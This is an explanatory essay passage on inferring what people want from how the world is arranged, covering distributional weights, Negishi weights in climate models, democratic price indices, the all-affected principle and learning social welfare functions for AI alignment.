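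*Is Putin's Popularity Real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2017) used this method in Russia in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80%, within 10 percentage points of what people said when asked directly. This suggests that people who stay silent under an authoritarian government don't always secretly oppose it. Most of the support seems to have been sincere at the time, though state control of television may have helped to produce it.

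In other cases, most people privately oppose a custom they all follow. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020), in *Misperceived Social Norms*, found that the vast majority of young married men in their Saudi Arabian study supported women working outside the home, but greatly underestimated how many other men agreed. Men who were told the true figure were more likely than the others to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, and months later their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for jobs.

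Opposition can also leave traces where nobody speaks out. James Scott lived in a Malaysian rice-farming village in the late 1970s, when combine harvesters were replacing poor labourers. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he describes how the poor avoided open confrontation but worked slowly, stole small amounts of rice, sabotaged machines and ridiculed the rich in private, while mostly deferring to them in person. Scott concluded that the poor hadn't accepted their position as just, although many believed they couldn't change it. Petty theft and slow work can have other causes, and Scott could interpret them only because he had spent about two years listening to people explain themselves.

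### How much should long survival count?

The household robot becomes more certain that Alice values the vase each day the vase survives, because she could have broken it on any of those days. If we apply the same calculation to a society, we have to allow for the possibility that people couldn't end an arrangement.

Suppose an arrangement people want has a 1% chance of ending each year because of wars and accidents. If people don't want it and have the power to end it, the chance is 5%. If they don't want it but have no power to end it, the chance is still 1%. The table shows how many times more likely the arrangement is to survive if people want it than if they don't. All the figures are invented.

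| Years of survival | People could certainly end it | 10% chance that they couldn't | 50% chance that they couldn't |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 62 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| 240 | about 19,900 | 10 | 2.0 |

If it is certain that people could have ended an arrangement, its survival for 240 years is overwhelming evidence that they wanted it. But even a 10% chance that they were powerless limits the evidence to 10 to 1, however long the arrangement lasts. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the probability that people couldn't end it, because an unwanted arrangement that lasts for centuries almost certainly does so among people who can't remove it. Once an arrangement is fairly old, a learner gains much more from finding out what people could have done about it than from learning that it is even older.

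### Exit, objection and renewed choice

David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) that staying in a country does not show consent to its government if a person has no free choice to leave. His example was a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day. Hume compared him to a man who was carried onto a ship in his sleep and does not consent to the captain's authority by staying aboard, since he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

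The survival of an arrangement is much better evidence that people accept it when they can easily leave. About three million people left East Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. The population was much more stable afterwards because the Wall kept people in, not because they had become more content. Walls, guards and punishments for leaving are evidence that the people who maintain an arrangement expect that others would otherwise leave.

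Making it easier to leave an arrangement can also improve it for people who stay. Stevenson and Wolfers (2006), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, studied American states that began to let one spouse end a marriage without the other's agreement. They found that domestic violence fell by roughly 30% and that fewer women killed themselves. States chose when to change their laws, so other social changes may explain part of this. Still, the results suggest that many earlier marriages had lasted on terms one spouse would have rejected if leaving had been easier.

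Freedom to object matters most when people can't leave, or when leaving would mean giving up something they can't replace. Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that exit can also weaken protest. If wealthy parents move their children out of a bad school, the school loses the parents whose complaints it was most likely to act on. Its survival then shows little about whether the remaining families accept it. It therefore matters whether the people with the fewest alternatives could complain safely, and whether their complaints ever changed anything.

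Even where people are free to leave and object, many keep an arrangement because it is already there. Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically. Participation was 86%, compared with 49% among similar employees who had to sign up themselves. Both groups could join or leave with little effort, so the difference can't reflect how many people wanted to save.

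An arrangement that people must periodically choose again gives better evidence that they accept it than survival alone, provided that they have a real alternative and that doing nothing doesn't count as a yes. Fourteen American states ask voters every ten to twenty years whether to hold a convention to revise the state constitution. A majority against a convention is better evidence of acceptance than another twenty years without a vote, although some voters may dislike the constitution but distrust the people who would rewrite it.

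## How can unequal weights be corrected, and what changes when they are?

An analyst who knows what each group gains and loses can correct unequal weights by reweighting those gains and losses before adding them up. Some governments, climate economists and statistical offices already do this. Reweighting can reverse the decision on a project that benefits rich people at the expense of poor people, but sometimes it changes little. In one of the best-known climate models, giving everyone equal weight raises the best worldwide carbon price by only about 15%.

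### Distributional weights

A distributional weight is a welfare weight that an analyst sets deliberately, usually higher for poorer people. The usual formula is

weight = (average income ÷ person's income)^η

The exponent η (eta) measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. *Normative Aspects in Modeling the Urgency of Climate Policy* (Zito Guerriero, Kapeller and Ankel-Peters, 2026) explains what different values of η mean. If η is 0, a dollar counts the same for everyone. If η is 1, losing 1% of their consumption is equally bad for rich and poor people. As η rises without limit, only the poorest person matters.

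Suppose the average income is $40,000, A earns $100,000 and B earns $20,000. A new road would be worth $1,000 to A, who would get to work faster, and would do $400 of harm to B, who lives beside it.

| η | A's weight | B's weight | A's weighted gain | B's weighted loss | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (unweighted) | 1 | 1 | +1,000 | −400 | +600 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 1.41 | +632 | −566 | +67 |
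| 1 | 0.4 | 2 | +400 | −800 | −400 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 2.83 | +253 | −1,131 | −878 |

The total becomes negative once η is above about 0.57. An analyst can therefore reject the road without knowing η precisely.

Using someone else's income as the reference, instead of the average, multiplies every weight by the same number, so it can't change the decision about the road. But it can cause mistakes if analysts weight only one side of the comparison. With η at 1, a $100 loss to someone who consumes $2,000 a year counts as $2,000 if the reference person consumes $40,000 a year, but as $100 if the reference person also consumes $2,000. Either figure works if the analyst expresses the costs of preventing the loss in the same unit.

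Bressler and Heal show that assigning the same value to preventing any death amounts to using weights of this kind. Governments that do this rarely describe it as weighting. Suppose people's willingness to pay for safety is proportional to their income, so that A would pay five times as much as B to avoid the same small risk of dying. With η at 1, B's dollars count five times as much as A's, so the two risks are valued equally.

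### Which governments use them?

The UK Treasury endorsed distributional weights in the 2022 edition of the Green Book, its manual for appraising policies and projects. According to Bressler and Heal, it meant them for policies with large effects on the distribution of income, and took its value of η from a 2008 study by Layard, Mayraz and Nickell. The study estimated η at 1.3, based on surveys of how happy people said they were. With that value, a pound for one person counts about eight times as much as a pound for someone with five times the income.

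The Treasury assumes an η of 1.0 when comparing the present with the future, although HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* also lists the estimate of 1.3 and a later one of 1.5. The government has therefore assumed that the value of extra money falls faster with income when it compares rich and poor people than when it compares one generation with a richer one.

The Treasury replaced the 2022 edition of the Green Book in February 2026. *Treasury unveils streamlined Green Book guidance* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the new edition is 40% shorter and is meant to balance investment better between regions, after concerns that earlier guidance had favoured London and the South East. Favouring poorer regions is a less precise correction than weighting by income, because poor regions have some rich residents and many poor people live in London.

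In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to assess the costs and benefits of regulations. OMB (2023) replaced its 20-year-old guidance, Circular A-4, with a version that let agencies use weights based on the marginal utility of income and suggested an η of 1.4. One of the eight peer reviewers of the draft had advised OMB to abandon the weights.

Under the new version, American agencies had the option of weighting regulations by income for less than a year. According to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*, it applied to proposed regulations from March 2024 and to other final regulations from January 2025. President Trump ordered its withdrawal at the end of January, and OMB rescinded it in February. The restored 2003 version calls for agencies to describe who gains and who loses, but does not include income weights. In April, OMB's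 director also revoked the 2023 version of separate guidance on federal spending programmes (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

Germany's government has used weights to estimate the damage from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide. Bressler and Heal cite guidance from 2019 in which losses to poorer people count for more.

### Would taxes do it better?

Many economists accept that a dollar is worth more to B than to A, but think governments should use taxes to help B. Suppose the government builds the road, taxes A an extra $500 and gives the money to B, with $50 lost to administration and reduced work. A is then $500 better off than without the road, and B is $50 better off. Both would prefer this to having no road, but the weighted analysis recommends not building it if η is 1. On this view, weights lead governments to turn down projects that could have benefited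 everyone.

As with the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, the argument only works if B actually gets the money. Whether taxes compensate people like B is disputed even within rich countries. Bressler and Heal point out that no world tax authority exists to compensate people for harm that crosses borders.

Economists also can't always decide how much of something is efficient and leave its distribution for later. How much people are willing to pay for a stable climate depends on how much money they have. If a large transfer made poor countries richer, they would be willing to pay more for emissions cuts, and the efficient amount of cuts would generally change too. Lang (2025), in *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World*, makes this point against economists who defend unweighted climate policy by pointing to transfers that could be made but won't be.

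### Who chooses the exponent?

The choice of η matters most when incomes are very unequal. If one person has five times another's income, raising η from 1 to 1.5 increases the poorer person's relative weight from 5 to about 11. If one has fifty times the other's income, the weight increases from 50 to about 354. Critics object that an analyst who picks between these numbers is making a moral judgement and presenting it as economics.

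The usual reply is that leaving out the weights is also a moral judgement. Adding up unweighted dollars is the same as setting η to 0, which nobody defends as a description of how much money matters to people. Bressler and Heal therefore prefer an η estimated from evidence about people's wellbeing or choices. This makes the choice less arbitrary but doesn't remove the judgement, because comparing people's answers to happiness surveys assumes that they all use the scale in the same way.

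Zito Guerriero and colleagues note that a single parameter, η, governs how analysts treat inequality, the passage of time and risk. Suppose the reference person consumes $40,000 today. Raising η from 1 to 1.5 increases the weight on someone who consumes $4,000 from 10 to about 32, but reduces the weight on someone in a richer future who consumes $80,000 from 0.5 to about 0.35. A higher η can therefore make climate damage look larger or smaller, depending on whether the damage mostly affects poor people today or rich people in the future. Economists can use different values for different purposes, as the UK Treasury has done, but they must then justify treating people in different places differently from people in different periods.

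### Can officials manipulate the weights?

An official who wants a project to pass could try several exponents and report the one that favors it most. A government can make this harder by fixing the exponent in advance and requiring agencies to publish unweighted results too. Stanton suggests a similar remedy for climate models, which is to present paired results so policymakers can see how much the weights matter.

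Finding out who ultimately pays is harder. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025), an assessment of the short-lived American guidance, discusses the modelling and data challenges. Suppose a safety rule costs a company $1,000. When η is 1, the cost counts as $400 if shareholders as rich as A pay it, but as $2,000 if the company raises its prices and customers as poor as B pay it. An official could change the result a great deal by choosing a convenient assumption about prices, and this would be harder to notice than an unusual value of η.

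Unweighted analysis avoids this problem because it counts $1,000 the same whoever pays it. That is a practical advantage, but it comes from ignoring whether $1,000 matters more to some people than to others.

### Climate models that keep the world unequal

Economists who study climate policy use integrated assessment models, which simulate the world economy and the climate together. William Nordhaus and colleagues developed one of the best known, RICE, which divides the world into 12 regions. Each region can spend some of its output on cutting emissions now, and warming later reduces each region's output by a different amount. Economists use the model to find the emissions cuts that maximize total welfare across regions and centuries.

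If every person's welfare counts equally, the easiest way to increase total welfare is to move money from rich regions to poor ones until incomes are equal, because extra money matters less to people who already have a lot. Modellers prevented this by weighting each region's welfare by the inverse of its marginal utility, as in Negishi's theorem about markets.

Stanton describes how modelers set the weights. They first run the model with no weights and no transfers between regions, and calculate how much an extra dollar would add to welfare in each region and period. They then set each region's weight to the inverse of this amount and run the model again. An extra dollar now adds the same amount to the weighted total in every region, so transfers between regions can't increase it. In RICE, the welfare of an American in 2025 gets about 70 times as much weight as the welfare of an African.

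The modellers had several reasons for this. Keller and colleagues, whom Stanton quotes, admitted that transfers would greatly improve welfare, but feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". Nordhaus and Yang thought large transfers were politically unrealistic. They also wanted a single global carbon price, because it cuts emissions at the lowest monetary cost. If avoiding a tonne costs $50 in one country and $10 in another, making the cut in the second saves $40.

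Nordhaus has also said that the maximisation is only a way of simulating competitive markets, and that it has no compelling moral force if the distribution of wealth is unacceptable. This is a reasonable defence of using the weights to predict what markets would do, but it doesn't justify calling the resulting carbon price the best one for the world.

### Stanton's objections

Stanton objects that the models apply diminishing marginal utility inconsistently. They count a dollar for a richer future generation as worth less than a dollar today, which reduces the importance of future climate damage and favours delay. But they don't count a dollar for a rich country as worth less than a dollar for a poor one; doing so would favour transfers to the poor.

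She also doubts that political difficulty justifies the weights. Rich countries already transfer some money through aid and debt relief, and modellers often use the same models to recommend emissions cuts that today's technology can't achieve. Her more modest complaint is that modellers aren't open about the weights. They often describe the procedure as equalising "the shadow price of capital", and few policymakers would guess from this phrase that the welfare of people in rich countries counts for more.

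Another objection, a technical one, is that RICE recalculates the weights in every period, while Negishi's original proof gives each person one weight for all time. Lang cites work by Anthoff, Dennig and Emmerling, which found that changing the weights distorts how regions value the present against the future, so the result isn't strictly Pareto efficient, even though efficiency was one of the method's main attractions.

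Few economists correct for inequality between countries when they estimate the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined a database of 515 studies of this damage and found that weights favouring poorer people have become rarer over time. Fewer than 5% of the papers from 2020 to 2025 used them.

### What equal weights do to the carbon price

Lang tested the effect of the weights in RICE. He kept the modellers' assumption that regions can't transfer money to one another, but imposed it as a separate constraint instead of building it into the weights. This answers the modellers' main practical reason for using Negishi weights, because a ban on transfers limits what the world can do for poor people without requiring anyone to count their welfare for less.

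He compared the usual method with two alternatives that give everyone equal weight. One sets a single global carbon price, and the other lets the price differ by region. The discount rate in the table is the rate at which future welfare loses weight simply because it is in the future. Prices are per tonne of carbon dioxide, in 2022 dollars.

| | Price in 2025, discount rate 1.5% | Price in 2025, discount rate 0.1% | Peak warming, discount rate 1.5% |
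| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negishi weights | $25 | $100 | 3.00°C |
| Equal weights, one price | $29 | $121 | 2.93°C |
| Equal weights, regional prices | $5 in Africa to $338 in the US | $23 in Africa to over $600 in the EU and Japan | 2.60°C |

With a single price, equal weights matter much less than the discount rate. They raise the price by 15% or 21%, while switching from the higher discount rate to the lower one quadruples it. Equal weights have a larger effect with regional prices. At the higher discount rate, total industrial emissions are then 21% lower than under Negishi weights.

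Equal weights can raise or lower a single carbon price, because poor regions pay the price as well as benefit from it. Suppose a small increase in the price would prevent damage worth 6 to the South and 4 to the North, and cost the South 4 and the North 6. In money, the benefits and costs are both 10, so the price is already right. If equal weights make each of the South's dollars count three times as much as the North's, the benefits are 3 × 6 + 4 = 22 and the costs are 3 × 4 + 6 = 18, so the price should rise. If the two regions' figures were swapped, the benefits would be 18 and the costs 22, so the price should fall.

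The South's share of the cost depends on how steeply its costs rise as it makes deeper cuts. If they rise steeply, a higher carbon price leads to few extra cuts there and little extra cost. Lang illustrates this with a simple model of a rich North and a poor South, which measures both the difficulty of cutting emissions and the damage from them relative to the size of each economy. Cutting emissions is equally hard for both. Equal weights raise the carbon price by 16% if extra emissions do twice as much damage to the South as to the North, and lower it by 17% if they do half as much.

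In RICE, the increase comes almost entirely from Africa, which has the highest damage relative to its economy and the fastest-growing population. When Lang removed Africa from the equal-weights calculation, peak warming returned to 3.00°C, as under Negishi weights. The same happened when he kept Africa in but assumed that rising temperatures would damage its economy only as much as they damage America's. The result therefore depends on one model's estimate of damage in one region, and a different estimate could shrink or even reverse the effect.

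### One dollar, one vote

Lang also calculated the single worldwide price that would be best for each region alone. In 2025, that price is $64 for Africa, $63 for the EU, $30 for the United States, $29 for India, $13 for China and $7 for Russia. Under some simplifying assumptions, Negishi weights produce the average of these preferred prices weighted by the size of each economy ("one dollar, one vote"). If utility is logarithmic, equal weights produce approximately the average weighted by population ("one person, one vote").

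A region's wealth doesn't fully determine the price it prefers. The EU wants a price almost as high as Africa's, because its costs rise steeply and other regions would make most of the extra cuts. The United States has the largest Negishi weight, but would prefer a slightly higher price in 2025 than the $25 those weights produce. The usual price is low mainly because Africa has so little influence on the average, not because it is the price Americans want.

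Regional prices also change who pays for emissions cuts. Spending a dollar on cuts reduces an African's welfare far more than an American's, so with equal weights, each region should cut emissions until the last tonne cut reduces welfare by the same amount everywhere. The American price of $338 is about 68 times the African price of $5, close to the ratio of 70 between the two regions' Negishi weights. Both ratios reflect how much more an extra dollar adds to welfare in Africa than in America.

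Under these prices, the poorest three regions emit more than they would under Negishi weights, but larger cuts by the richer regions more than offset this. The cuts cost rich regions money for a long time, although every region is better off after 2150 because there is less warming. Factories might also move to places with low carbon prices, so governments would need border charges or binding emissions limits to prevent this. Equal weights reduce the harm that climate policy does to poor people, but without transfers they do little to reduce poverty, and incomes remain almost as unequal as before.

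### Whose prices count as inflation?

An ordinary consumer price index has the same bias towards people with more money. Statisticians weight each product by its share of total spending, so a household that spends ten times as much as another has ten times the influence on the index. Economists call this a plutocratic index. A democratic index is the simple average of each household's own inflation rate.

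Suppose A spends $90,000 a year, 10% of it on food, and B spends $10,000, 40% of it on food. Food prices rise by 10% and nothing else changes. A's cost of living rises by 1% and B's by 4%. The plutocratic index rises by 1.3%, because food is $13,000 of the $100,000 they spend together. The democratic index rises by 2.5%.

The democratic index gives the same result as distributional weights with an exponent of 1, if spending replaces income. The price rise costs A $900 and B $400. Average spending is $50,000, so A's weight is 50,000 ÷ 90,000 and B's is 50,000 ÷ 10,000, or 5. The weighted losses are $500 and $2,000. Their average is $1,250, which is 2.5% of average spending.

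The gap between the democratic and plutocratic price indices depends on which prices are rising. If every price rises at the same rate, the indices rise equally. If the prices of necessities such as food and energy rise fastest, the democratic index rises more, because poorer households spend a larger share of their budgets on necessities. It rises less if prices rise fastest for things that mostly richer households buy.

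The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes Household Costs Indices, which give each household equal weight and show separate results for groups such as renters, pensioners and families with children. They include mortgage interest, which the UK's main consumer price index leaves out, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of equal weights. Counting each household once also gives a family of five the same influence as someone who lives alone, and an index that counted each person once could give a different result.

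### Separate figures for each group

All these corrections use separate information about each group. The analyst of the road knows what A gains and what B loses. RICE has separate estimates of damage and costs for each of its 12 regions, and the ONS has surveys of what different households buy. A learner that sees only the present state of the world has a single combined result, and knowing the original weights wouldn't be enough to separate it by group.

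Suppose a learner somehow knew that, in the earlier dam example, A's weight was 0.8, B's was 0.2 and the dam had raised the weighted sum by 0.4. A might have gained 1 while B lost 2 (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4), or A might have gained 0.5 while B was unaffected (0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4). With equal weights of 0.5, the total is −0.5 in the first case and +0.25 in the second, so the learner would judge the dam harmful in one case and beneficial in the other. To find out which case is real, the learner would need to ask B how the dam affected her, or find a record of it.

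## Who counts as affected, and can missing preferences be recovered?

Almost anyone could count as affected by a change to the world, but an analyst can recover only some of the preferences of people who had little influence on the existing one. Living people can say what they want, and some of the dead left records. Nobody can ask future people what they want, and animals can show their preferences only through their behavior.

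A real dam affects far more people than the two in the earlier example. Before anyone can reweight their gains and losses, someone has to decide who the affected parties are, meaning everyone whose interests the dam helps or harms, whether or not they had a say in building it.

### The all-affected principle

Under the all-affected principle, everyone a decision affects should have a say in it. *The All Affected Interests Principle in Democratic Theory and Practice* (Warren, 2017) traces the idea to a maxim of Roman private law, "what touches all must be approved by all". Political philosophers now use it to tackle the boundary problem, which is that a democracy can't decide by vote who gets to vote, because someone would first have to decide who could vote on that.

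The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a vote on it is hard to apply, because whom a decision affects depends on what people decide, and that depends on who takes part. Suppose a town votes on a dam that would take water from villagers downstream. If the villagers have no vote, the town builds the dam, which affects them, so they should have had a vote. If they do have a vote, they stop the dam, which then doesn't affect them, so they shouldn't have had one. Goodin (2007) points out this kind of circularity in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*.

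One could include everyone either result would affect. That brings in the villagers, but choosing what to vote on is also a decision. The town could have voted on sending the money to flood victims abroad, who would then have had a stake. Goodin concludes that a consistent version covers everyone who might be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda, which gives nearly everyone in the world a say in nearly everything. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that this is the only coherent reading, but argues that the principle can then no longer serve its original purpose of drawing boundaries.

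Narrower versions leave out people who seem to have a claim. If only the options under consideration count, whoever sets the agenda can exclude others, and the flood victims have no say unless someone proposes helping them. A version that covers only people whom the decision will probably affect would exclude the 10,000 people living below the dam if it had a 1% chance of collapsing and killing them all, even though the expected loss would be 100 lives. Limiting the principle to serious effects requires someone to set a threshold, and it ignores small losses that add up, such as a million people each losing an hour, which totals more than a century.

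The all-subjected principle instead gives a say only to people whom the decision-makers can coerce, mainly through law. Valentini, in *Who Should Decide* (2024), describes it and the all-affected principle as the two leading views, ahead of a third that favours people with shared national, social or cultural ties. If the villagers live across a border, the all-subjected principle gives them no say, even though they lose their water. It may also include more people than its supporters want. Arash Abizadeh has argued that border controls coerce foreigners, who should therefore have a say in them.

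Miller, in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), finds neither principle satisfactory. He argues that we have to settle three questions together: who decides, where and to whom the decisions apply, and which issues are on the agenda.

Others doubt that being affected gives anyone a right to a say. Robert Nozick's example in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) is a woman with four suitors. Her choice of husband affects all four, but nobody thinks they should vote on it. *Why the all-affected principle is groundless* (2021) rejects three possible reasons for including affected people: protecting their interests, self-government and welfare.

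These disputes matter less for adding up gains and losses than for voting. If everyone has one vote, a townsperson who barely notices the dam has as much say as a villager who loses her water. In a weighted sum, someone whom the dam doesn't affect adds zero, so including her doesn't change the total. An analyst can therefore accept Goodin's broad answer and still get a sensible result if she can estimate the effects on people nobody thought to ask. Nozick's example remains a problem because the combined disappointment of four suitors could outweigh the woman's own wishes, so the analyst also has to decide which interests belong in the sum.

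### The dead, future people and animals

Many powerful people who are now dead shaped the present world far more than most living people have. They drew its borders, laid out its cities and wrote many of its laws. It is unclear whether anything we do now can affect them. If wellbeing consists of experiences, nothing can harm them any more, but if it consists of getting what one wanted, ignoring a will or building over a grave may still harm them.

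Who counts as affected determines how an analyst has to correct the values inferred from the existing world. If only living people count, the analyst has to remove the influence of the dead. If the dead count too, the analyst has to add weight for those who had almost no power, such as enslaved people who built houses and cleared fields following other people's plans.

Future people have had no say. Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that leaving them out doesn't breach the all affected principle, because we can't affect people who will live several generations from now. The usual argument for such a claim is the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous. A dam changes where people live and whom they meet, so after a few generations it changes who is born. Someone born 200 years later because of the dam can't complain that it made her worse off, since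 she wouldn't otherwise have existed.

Many people find this hard to accept as a reason to ignore the harm. Burying poison that will leak in 200 years seems wrong no matter who lives there by then. A weighted sum can count whoever turns out to exist, but the analyst then needs a way to compare populations of different sizes, and philosophers have struggled to find one.

Working out what future people will want is also a problem. They will almost certainly need clean water, but nobody knows what they will think about cities, families or religion. Since 2016, Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner who advises public bodies and reviews their decisions. The commissioner can speak up for future people's likely needs, but those people can't appoint or dismiss her, so she has to rely on her own judgement of what they would want.

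Animals are affected parties on any view that gives their interests weight. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year for meat. The farms that raise these animals reflect what farmers and customers want, so a learner that assumed the animals had designed the farms would infer that they prefer to live in cages.

Researchers can learn more about what animals want by giving them a choice. In *Frustrations of fur-farmed mink* (2001), Georgia Mason and colleagues let mink push open weighted doors to reach things their cages lacked. The mink worked hardest to reach a pool of water. Shutting them out of the pool raised a stress hormone about as much as shutting them out of their food. An ordinary mink cage has no pool, so we couldn't tell from the cage alone that mink want one.

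### Weighting by the inverse of influence

Statisticians routinely correct for surveys that reach some people more often than others. If a survey reaches 1 in 100 city residents and 1 in 1,000 rural residents, they count each city answer 100 times and each rural answer 1,000 times. An analyst could similarly weight each group's imprint on the world by the inverse of its influence, so a group with a tenth of another's influence would get ten times the weight.

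Reweighting can't help a group with no influence. If a survey has no rural answers, the statistician has none to weight more heavily, and she can only assume that rural people resemble some of the people she did reach.

For a group with a little influence, the correction works but makes the result noisy. Suppose a survey has 95 answers from one group and 5 from another, and the answers vary equally within each group. If the statistician gives each group half the weight, the variance of the average is

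(0.5² ÷ 95) + (0.5² ÷ 5) ≈ 0.053

times the variance of a single answer. An ordinary sample of only 19 people would be equally precise. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly split, the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to about 22. More answers from the first group would hardly help. Even with a million of them, the survey would be only as precise as a sample of 20.

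Pollsters run into this problem. In October 2016, Nate Cohn reported in the *New York Times* that one national poll gave a 19-year-old Black man in Illinois up to 30 times the weight of the average respondent, because the panel included few people like him. He supported Donald Trump, and his answers alone could improve Trump's margin in the poll by about one percentage point.

Recovering missing preferences is harder than reweighting a survey. A survey contains separate answers, and the statistician knows which group each one came from, but nobody can isolate B's influence on a dam and multiply it by four. Statisticians also usually know how likely they were to reach each person, often because they designed the sample. Influence is much harder to measure, because an outcome alone doesn't show whether people got their way because they had more power or because they had stronger preferences.

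A lack of power also changes what people do, whereas being hard to reach for a survey needn't change a person's answer. Suppose poor families on the edge of a city live in corrugated iron houses because they can't afford anything else. If an analyst counted their houses twenty times over to make up for their lack of power, she would conclude that people want much more corrugated iron.

### Where the missing information could come from

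The obvious way to recover living people's missing preferences is to ask them. A survey still has to reach people whom officials often miss, such as migrants without papers, and it can't show whether someone has lowered her hopes to fit what she can get.

Deliberation, in which people hear evidence and discuss it before answering, may help recover missing preferences. In 1983, about two thirds of Irish voters approved a constitutional amendment that severely restricted abortion. In 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 randomly chosen people heard from experts and campaigners, and 64% of those voting recommended making abortion lawful for any reason, at least early in pregnancy. In a referendum the following year, 35 years after the original vote, about two thirds of voters supported removing the restriction.

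Unequal power can affect how much each person says in a discussion. In mock juries in the 1950s, Fred Strodtbeck and colleagues found that men spoke more than women, and that people with high-status jobs spoke more than those with low-status jobs. The choice of whom to ask also matters. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest that the people most directly at risk from a harm could be the ones to judge it, partly because they tend to know more about it.

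We can't question the dead, but some left testimony. Between 1936 and 1938, the US Federal Writers' Project collected more than 2,300 accounts from people who had once been enslaved. Many had been children when slavery ended, and most of the interviewers were white, which affected what people told them. Susan Hamlin of Charleston praised her former owner to a white interviewer, but she told a Black interviewer about whippings and families torn apart by sales.

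Records of resistance are often more reliable because resisting was dangerous. Newspaper advertisements for people who had escaped from slavery show that they wanted to leave badly enough to risk severe punishment. This puts a lower limit on how strong their preference was, which a survey answer doesn't. But the advertisements don't show what they hoped to do once free, and the absence of an advertisement doesn't show that someone was content, since some people stayed because they couldn't take their children.

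People's behaviour after a constraint is removed can also reveal preferences that the constraint had hidden. Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated in *One Kind of Freedom* (1977) that after emancipation, the hours worked per person in the rural Black population of the American South fell by 28–37%. Many women and children spent less time in the fields. Anyone who had inferred preferences from behaviour under slavery would have badly overestimated how much enslaved people were willing to work.

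Even this evidence doesn't show what people would choose if they were entirely free. Most former slaves owned no land, and several southern states soon passed laws that punished Black people who couldn't prove they had a job. Some preferences also change when people gain new options. And the evidence comes too late for people who died before the constraint disappeared.

### Learning a welfare function from judgements

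Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, start from a decision-maker's judgements instead of the state of the world. They assume that an official ranks policies by a weighted power mean:

M = (w₁u₁^p + w₂u₂^p + … + wₙuₙ^p)^(1/p)

Here uᵢ is a person's utility, wᵢ is her weight, and the weights add up to 1. The number p measures how much the official cares about equality. If p is 1, the formula is a weighted sum. As p falls, the worst-off people matter more, and in the limit only the worst-off person counts.

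Suppose two people have equal weights, and an official must choose between a policy that gives them utilities of 9 and 1 and a policy that gives each 4. If p is 1, the official prefers the first policy, since its mean is 5. If p is close to 0, the formula is close to the geometric mean, which is 3 for the first policy and 4 for the second, so the official prefers the second. An observer who sees enough choices of this kind can work out both p and the weights. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that the number of choices needed grows only slightly faster than the number of people, even if some choices are mistaken.

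Pardeshi and colleagues tested their algorithm on data from an American non-profit that distributes donated food. Earlier researchers had estimated how much each of 18 donors, volunteers, staff members and recipient organisations valued sending a donation to each of hundreds of places. The team picked a value of p and random weights, used them to generate noisy judgements, and checked whether the algorithm could recover p and the weights. It came closer to the true weights with more data and less noise. With only pairwise comparisons, its estimates of p varied more.

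This shows that the algorithm can find an answer the researchers already knew. The judgements were simulated, so the test doesn't show what the non-profit's staff value. The method can separate weights from utilities only because someone has already measured the utilities, so it can't recover the preferences of a group nobody asked. If the official ignores that group, the algorithm should learn a weight of zero for it.

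Pardeshi and colleagues acknowledge that copying a decision-maker's choices may raise ethical questions, but they think limiting the method to power-mean formulas reduces the risk. The restriction excludes some strange formulas but still allows very unequal weights.

### Who sets the new weights?

Better data can't settle how much each person should count. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) treats learning each party's preferences as a statistical task and combining them as a moral choice. Rosenfeld and Xu (2026), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, assign that choice to a "social planner", a real or imaginary figure who represents society. They point out that weighting everyone equally is also a value judgement. A company that trains a model to be accurate on average makes that judgement even if it doesn't intend to.

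A real planner has a great deal of power. In the dam example, the planner decides whether to build the dam by setting A's weight. A government that depends on A's donations has a reason to set that weight high, so the correction can reproduce the inequality it was supposed to remove.

Harsanyi tried to avoid leaving the choice to any particular person. He imagined someone choosing a society in which she has an equal chance of being anyone. She would maximise average utility, which gives everyone the same weight. But someone still has to decide who counts as "anyone". If only citizens count, the villagers across the border get no weight, and if hens count too, human beings become a small minority.

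Randomly chosen assemblies, published weights and a right of appeal would make it harder for one group to control the result. They would give more people a share in the power to set weights, but they would need protection from anyone who stands to lose from them.

### Norms that people could agree on

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose doing without a common set of weights. They doubt that people will ever agree on how to compare everyone's gains, and they think no realistic AI developer has an incentive to build a system that is impartial towards all of humanity. A single system that tried to maximise everyone's combined preferences would also concentrate power in whoever built it. They therefore want many AI systems, each following norms that its stakeholders have negotiated for its role.

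In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted stories, so adding up users' answers favours building it. Under a negotiated norm, copyright holders might have a veto, either because they could reasonably reject the majority's wish or because everyone would accept the veto if they understood its effects. Neither reason requires calculating how many readers' enjoyment equals one writer's loss.

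Agreeing on a rule can be easier than agreeing on values. Two flatmates may never settle how to weigh one's discomfort at 17 degrees against the other's at 21, but they could agree that both should have the thermostat code.

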